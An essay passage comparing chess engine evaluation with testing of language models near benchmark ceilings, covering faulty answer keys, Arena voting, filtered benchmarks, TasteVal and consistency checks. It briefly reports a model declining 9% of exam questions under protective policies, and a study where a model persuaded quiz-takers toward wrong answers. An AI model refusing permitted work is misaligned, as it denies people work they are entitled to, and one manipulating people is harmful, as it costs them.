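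For human players, a stronger engine largely solves the problem. *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 5* (2025), University at Buffalo lecture notes on the model, describes Stockfish analysis that usually searches at least 200 million positions per move judged. The best engines have no clearly stronger judge. A tester can give an engine more time to check its own moves, but it will still have many of the same blind spots. In Haque and colleagues' example with the three king moves, a copy of Leela searching four times as long would have missed the mistake.

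Engines also disagree with one another. Guid and Bratko show ten programs evaluating one position from a 1914 game at values from −0.35 to +0.20. *Diversifying AI* (2023) considers it uncertain whether the top engines are near optimal play, since they keep improving from one TCEC season to the next and still blunder with limited search. Slides from the University of Alberta (2024) conclude that nobody can estimate how close the programs are to perfect play, except in special cases such as endings.

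### Many perfect moves, some better than others

In a drawn position, scoring against a tablebase gives full marks to every move that keeps the draw, so a player who sets the opponent difficult problems scores the same as one who plays safe, dull moves. In a lost position, no move counts as a mistake, so stubborn defence earns no credit either.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, consider a broader definition of a mistake that would also count a drawing move if another drawing move gave the opponent more chances to go wrong. They did not use this definition, which would require estimating how opponents respond and would make the score inexact.

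An engine judge has the opposite fault of giving different evaluations to moves with the same value. If all three moves in the worked example keep the draw, none is a mistake, but the model still lowers the rating of somebody who often plays the third. That may be reasonable if the move makes the draw harder to hold. Anderson and colleagues note that an engine may also prefer one of two moves that lead to the same result in practice, and they could find no clear rule for turning evaluations into errors.

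Regan's basic equations give moves with equal evaluations equal probabilities, but players choose the first one on the engine's list more often. The model therefore originally gave each later move in a tie 0.58 times the probability of the move before it. Players probably prefer the first move because it looked better at shallow search, which is closer to how people see the position.

### Harder positions produce more errors

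Anderson and colleagues examined 24.6 million decisions by amateurs in three-minute online games and 880,000 by strong tournament players, all in positions with at most six pieces. They measured the danger of a position by the share β of its legal moves that are mistakes. If a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given mistake, the chance of a mistake is

β / (c − (c − 1) × β).

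The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players. This c is unrelated to Regan's. When nine in ten possible moves are mistakes, the formula gives the tournament players an error rate of 8.3%. When three in ten are mistakes, it gives the amateurs 2.8%. In the data, too, players rated 2700 erred more often in the dangerous positions than players rated 1200 did in the safer ones. In a few common positions, stronger players even erred more often than weaker ones.

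A player's average error therefore depends heavily on the positions in the sample. The Buffalo notes report an extreme case for a group of players rated under 2000. Regan's model rated them below 1100 on moves they had thought about for at least 300 seconds and above 2800 on moves they made within eight seconds, presumably because the slow moves were the hard ones. The model accounts for the evaluations of the alternative moves, but positions with the same evaluations can differ greatly in how hard the best move is to see.

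The 1984 title match between Karpov and Kasparov shows the effect at the highest level. Regan rates the play in games 1 to 9 at 2588 and in games 10 to 29 at 3002, although the players' official ratings averaged 2710. Nineteen of the later 20 games were draws. The later games averaged only about 41 analysed moves each, compared with 65 for the earlier ones, so many were probably short and quiet. An improvement of 400 points within one match is hard to believe, though the players may also have become more careful.

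Capablanca's first place among the champions has a similar explanation. Guid and Bratko say that his score reflects his tendency to play simple positions, and that the problem of adjusting scores for difficulty is not fully solved. A player who seeks complicated positions will make more errors than a quiet player, but may still win more games because opponents make even more errors.

Testers can remove this bias by giving every player the same positions, as the tablebase studies do, but then players get no credit for creating difficulties for their opponents. Regan's rating has the same gap when applied to real games. Regan and colleagues acknowledge that it measures only how players handle the problems they face, and that it may need to include the problems they set for their opponents.

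## Testing AI systems near the highest possible score

Most tests of AI systems resemble the tablebase studies. Every system gets the same problems, and a grader compares its answers with a key. AI researchers call such a test a benchmark. When the best systems come close to the highest possible score, the test can no longer show which is better, much as a long run of draws can't. This has happened repeatedly to benchmarks for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Testers have responded with methods similar to most of those used in chess.

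### Ceilings that come from the test

Leading models were already scoring over 90% on some older tests, so Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected hard questions from specialists in many academic fields for *Humanity's Last Exam*. The best model in their paper answered 8% correctly. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis, which runs benchmarks independently of model developers, listed a best score of 55.5% on the test. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

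That seems to leave a quarter of the exam still to solve, but even a perfect solver would probably score well below 100%, partly because models refuse some questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a news article from June 2026, reports that the earlier model Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 9% of the exam's questions under Anthropic's protective policies. Some testers let an older model answer in its place, while others counted each refusal as a failure. Under the second rule, a model that refuses 9% of the questions can't score above 91%, even if it could solve them all.

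Wrong answer keys probably matter more. A model that correctly answers a question with a wrong key loses the point. Hard benchmarks tend to accumulate these questions because their makers keep the questions that models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, rejected proposed questions that leading models could answer. Suppose that 5 of every 100 proposed questions have a wrong key, and that the models solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 76 sound questions and keeps 19, but it keeps all five faulty ones, so 21% of the remaining questions are faulty.

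In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500 questions with help from several language models. They accepted 668 as released, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some corrections changed only the worked explanation, which does not affect scores. The next table shows the percentage of text-only questions that each of seven models answered correctly before and after the corrections. The last two columns cover only the questions where the team changed the wording or the answer.

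| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
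| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

For most of the models, the gain over all questions is about 26% of the gain on the changed ones, so the team must have changed about a quarter of the questions. On those, the models matched the original key only 17% to 40% as often as the corrected one. A perfect solver that did the same would score between 78% and 84% on the original exam, or less if some of the 689 unsettled questions are also faulty. A score of 74.2% may therefore be close to the maximum. A score well above that range would suggest that a model had seen the answer key, since knowledge alone would not lead it to the key's wrong answers.

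This estimate is rough, and the corrections may inflate the models' scores. The checkers used several models' answers as evidence when they repaired questions, which could have biased some of the new answers towards those that models tend to give. However, the corrections did not change the ranking of the seven models, except to break one tie.

Errors in the answer key do more harm when the models are nearly perfect. If a share k of the answers in the key is wrong and a model errs on a share m of the questions, its score is about (1 − m) × (1 − k). On a benchmark where 3% of the key is wrong, a model that errs on 0.5% of questions scores 96.5%, and one that errs on 2% scores 95.1%. The second model makes four times as many mistakes, but its measured error rate is only 1.4 times as high, and an observer could easily blame the key for all the measured errors of both models.

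Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) showed in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that errors in benchmark answer keys had hidden failures by leading models. They revised examples from 15 popular benchmarks to remove wrong and ambiguous answers. With the cleaner keys, the models still failed some simple problems, including elementary-school math word problems.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers also grouped the questions into families of four variants and gave credit only for consistent success across a family and repeated tries. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and their scores spread out to between 80.5% and 92.4%.

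Much of that change is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time. Like counting chess results by pairs, the stricter rule spreads the scores out without adding much evidence about which model is better. It does show that a user who needs the right answer every time will notice errors that seem negligible at a score of 97%. Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra thinking time helped less with them than with text questions.

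### Ratings from users' votes

Language models do not play against each other when they answer questions, so head-to-head ratings need someone to pick the winner. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known site for such comparisons, a user types a request, two unnamed models respond, and the user chooses the better response or declares a tie. The site fits an Elo-like rating scale to the votes, counting a tie as half a win for each model.

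This creates the same compression as in chess. If half of all requests are too easy to separate two models, and the stronger model wins every vote on the other half, it scores 75%, which is a lead of 191 points. If users pick at random on the easy requests instead of declaring ties, the lead is the same, but the variance per vote rises from 0.0625 to 0.1875, so the site needs three times as many votes for the same precision.

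Arena ratings also depend on which models companies enter. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a few companies, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, could test several private versions of a model and publish only the rating of the one they preferred. The Bradley–Terry model behind the ratings assumes that the published results are an unbiased sample. In the paper's simulation, a company that picked the best of ten versions raised its highest score by about 100 points. If the ten scores follow a bell curve, that gain implies a standard deviation of about 65 points.

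Part of such a gain could be real, since a company that tests ten versions may find a better one. To check, the researchers entered several private versions of their own on the live site. Submitting more than one gave an advantage even when the versions were identical or nearly so, and any gain from identical versions is luck. The researchers who compared ten chess openings retested one finding with new games, but a rating list that includes only the winning version gives readers no such retest.

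Users vote for the responses they like, which are not always the most accurate. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers may fit their models to the formats and subjects popular on the site. Better-looking responses would then raise a model's rating without any gain in knowledge or reasoning. Similarly, the handicap programs were trained to beat human players, so their results do not measure their strength in ordinary chess.

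Language models have also played full games of chess against each other, with the rules deciding who won. In August 2025, eight general-purpose models competed in a knockout event on Google's Kaggle platform. All four quarter-finals ended 4–0, and OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by the same score in the final. Draws were not a problem, because the models played far below the level of chess engines and one of them repeatedly failed to make legal moves. The event showed clear differences between the models, but in a skill that few people use them for.

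### Keeping the questions that still separate models

The closest counterpart to unbalanced openings is a benchmark whose makers have removed the questions that every strong model solves. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from its Intelligence Index because models had saturated it. The index is a weighted average of several benchmarks. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined version of 1,000 questions from the original organisers. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on it, 68%.

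The company applied the filter to CritPt, a benchmark of 70 research-level physics questions. Seven leading models had each tried every question five times, and the index now leaves out the 30 questions that all seven solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models always solve the other 30, their scores on all 70 would be 84% and 78%. The filter therefore widens the gap from about 6 points to 11, but the evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better stays the same, because questions that both models always solve work like double wins. The benefit to the tester is 43% fewer runs.

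This filter is also conservative. If all seven models could solve a question 95% of the time, they would have only a 17% chance of succeeding in all 35 attempts, so a question that barely separates the models would usually remain. A stricter filter would remove more of these, but questions with wrong answer keys would then make up a larger share of the remaining questions, because no model solves them.

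Comparing a model with itself gives a cleaner sign that harder questions widen gaps. Users can set how long some models reason before answering. Between its lowest and highest settings, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gained 10 points on the previous version of the index and 20 on the new one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 20 and 29 points, respectively. The new index changed several benchmarks at once, so the figures don't show which change mattered most.

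A test that suits the leaders may be too hard for everyone else. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks, the top three models scored between 58% and 63%. Among models that anyone can download, the best scored 13% and most scored below 10%. Those models may differ considerably in ability, but scores this low can't differ by much. TCEC avoids a similar problem by using milder openings in its lower leagues, but a single index has no leagues.

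### TasteVal: the same result with less computing

The closest equivalent to a time handicap is to give people and models the same budget for experiments and measure how much of it each needs to reach the same result. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used this method in *TasteVal* to measure what they call experimental research taste, skill at designing experiments and interpreting their results.

The eight tasks are open-ended problems from AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile requests. In each run, the model under test acts as a researcher who may describe experiments but not write their code. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code, carries out the experiment and reports the result. The researcher then plans the next experiment. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, or after 120 hours in total.

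Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for the same role, with the same budgets and coding assistant. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt on each became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then tested 20 language models, with six runs per task.

Two runs seldom end with the same score, so the comparison uses the weaker run's final score. The weaker run counts as taking its full 40 hours, and the stronger run counts as taking only the time it needed to reach that score. If a model needs 20 hours to reach the expert's final score, its compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It would match the best expert attempt with about 17 hours of computing against the expert's 40, though the interval runs from about 9 to 35 hours.

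The method has an advantage over a plain score near the top of a scale. The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that, while their final scores relative to the expert's doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Suppose a task has reached the stage where each doubling of computing adds only 0.1 to the relative score. Leads of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 then correspond to multipliers of 2, 4 and 8. This may explain part of the difference between the two trends. Similarly, in chess, a small rating gain for a strong engine can equal a lot of extra time.

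The multiplier also has a ceiling. Once a model passes the expert's best score, only the time it took to get there counts, so further improvement adds nothing. Jaffe and Sherburn avoid this by comparing newer models with Claude Opus 5.0 and older ones with GPT-4, then multiplying the ratios to convert everything to the expert's scale. Rating lists similarly connect distant players through chains of games. Their method depends on the ratios carrying over from one comparison to the next.

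Some features of the study probably make the multiplier too low. The expert figure is the best of at least two attempts per task, while the model's figure is an average. The model also cost $282 a run, against $9,123 for an expert, and might have done better with more spending. Other features probably make the multiplier too high. Every task had a quick, reliable score to guide the next experiment, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the experts had the scoring method, so their results might also have fallen without it.

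The tasks don't include choosing which problem to study. The researchers also had a model classify 540 of the language models' official submissions by originality and found none with a component new to the literature. The human submissions had none either, so the model's lead over the experts did not come from originality.

### Checking answers against each other

All of these methods need a known answer, a score or a judge. Some tasks have none of these, because the system is better at the task than its examiners or the answer will be known only later. For such tasks, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed looking for pairs of answers from the system that cannot both be right.

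If neither side in a chess position can castle, reflecting the board from left to right doesn't change who is winning. An engine that rates White as winning in one version and Black in the other has misjudged at least one of them, and a tester can detect the error without knowing which evaluation is wrong. Fluri and colleagues found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations to equivalent boards. They found similar faults in two areas that have no solver. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse, although a record can't get worse. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a serious crime to the defendant's criminal record.

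Consistency checks give a lower limit on the number of mistakes. If 10% of the pairs of answers conflict, at least 5% of the answers are wrong, because each conflict contains at least one error. The checks give no upper limit, since an engine that evaluates every position at 0.00 would never contradict itself but would be useless.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether consistent forecasters are also more accurate in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured how much a trader could earn from a forecaster's contradictions. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, the trader can sell it a bet on each for 60 cents, collecting $1.20 and paying out at most $1. They found that models with fewer contradictions also made more accurate forecasts. Consistency is therefore a useful early signal of accuracy on questions whose answers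 are years away, as long as nobody trains the model for consistency itself.

Testers now use such checks routinely. Artificial Analysis, for example, includes AA-Symmetry in an index of models that make decisions. It checks whether a model's decision stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded, and whether the decision reverses when the question is negated. Reordering the options is the closest a written test comes to switching sides in a game, because it exposes a model that favours whichever option comes first.

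### Do some real tasks have low ceilings?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that there are relatively few mental tasks where AI can surpass people by as much as it has in chess. In many others, they say, chance limits how well anyone can do, and skilled people are already near that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

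The mathematics of forecasting gives this argument some force. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose an event really has a 70% chance. A perfect forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21,

and no amount of skill can lower it. A forecaster who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. The error of ten percentage points costs only 0.01, and a tester would need about 340 such events before the better forecaster's lead reached two standard errors. Luck hides skill here in the way that draws do in chess.

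The disagreement is about how close people are to the limit. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best language model on its benchmark, ForecastBench, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, where lower is better. Superforecasters, a group of people with excellent forecasting records, scored 0.081. The institute's trend line suggested that models would match them in about November 2026, with a wide margin of error. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that models will stop near the superforecasters' score, so reaching it would be compatible with their view. Only a clear lead over the best people would count against it.

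ForecastBench cannot show where the limit is, because an election happens once and nobody learns its true probability. Experiments can be repeated, and Jaffe and Sherburn used this to measure a limit. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their study, and ran 24 experiments nine times each with different random settings to estimate how much the scores varied by chance. This gave a minimum error of at least 0.21 on their scale, where lower is better. Predicting that each experiment would score the same as the previous one gave an error of 0.61. The best models had closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and at the current rate would close 90% of it by late 2030. Models are therefore still well short of the limit on this task. The study did not record how well people predict the same results, so it can't show whether people are close to the limit.

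For persuasion, there is already some evidence against the prediction. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a paid quiz while a partner, either a person with a cash incentive or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to talk them into particular answers. The model was more persuasive than the human partners, whether it argued for correct or wrong answers. When it argued for wrong answers, it lowered the quiz-takers' earnings, so they were acting against their own interests.

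A defender of the prediction could reply that the sums were small and the human persuaders were not trained professionals. People may be much harder to persuade when they could lose their savings. The experiment shows that a 2024 model could beat motivated amateurs in a short conversation, but it does not settle the limit when the stakes are high.

Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the limit on a single forecast and still underestimate the practical gap between people and models. A person and a model with equal Brier scores may differ greatly in cost, as can two engines that draw every game. In TasteVal, a run by the best model cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. A forecaster with that advantage could cover far more questions or update each forecast every hour, which might matter more than a small gain in accuracy. The proposed ceiling applies to the quality of an answer,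 and a test of quality alone won't measure these gains.

### Where the comparison with games fails

Most AI benchmarks have no sides to exchange, so testers cannot use game pairs. They can still give two models the same questions and compare the results question by question, which cancels differences in difficulty in much the same way. But a fixed list of questions, like a set of tablebase positions, does not test how well a model creates problems for an opponent. A benchmark can therefore reward soundness but miss a large difference in exploitation, which would matter in negotiation or computer security.

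Every chess position has a game-theoretic value, but many useful tasks have no agreed best answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. To get a usable answer key, the researchers had to discuss their disagreements, and the team kept only their strongly held judgments. Even then, people agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, but with only 92 pairs of proposals, the margin of error was about ten percentage points, so the model may have been little better than guessing.

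Agreement with people is a poor measure of a system that is better than they are. A model with perfect judgment would lose points whenever it disagreed with researchers who were wrong, just as a perfect chess player would lose points if a weaker engine judged its moves. Better judges could fix this, as could scoring the model against the eventual results of the research. However, most proposals take years to produce results, and those that nobody carries out never do.

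Some tasks have no highest score, unlike chess, where no result is better than a win. A program can always be faster or cover more cases, and a research project can always find out more. Choosing a unit is usually a bigger problem than ties in these tasks, because a 10% improvement may be trivial in one project and a breakthrough in another. Jaffe and Sherburn solved this by converting scores to computing time. They also chose tasks where the best achievable score is far beyond what experts reached, so that models could pass the human baseline without reaching the maximum.

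Where no such conversion exists, testers often compare a model with a standard that people set for each other. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of the institute's index of benchmark results. Such a standard shows whether a model is good enough for the job, but not how far its work is from the best possible.
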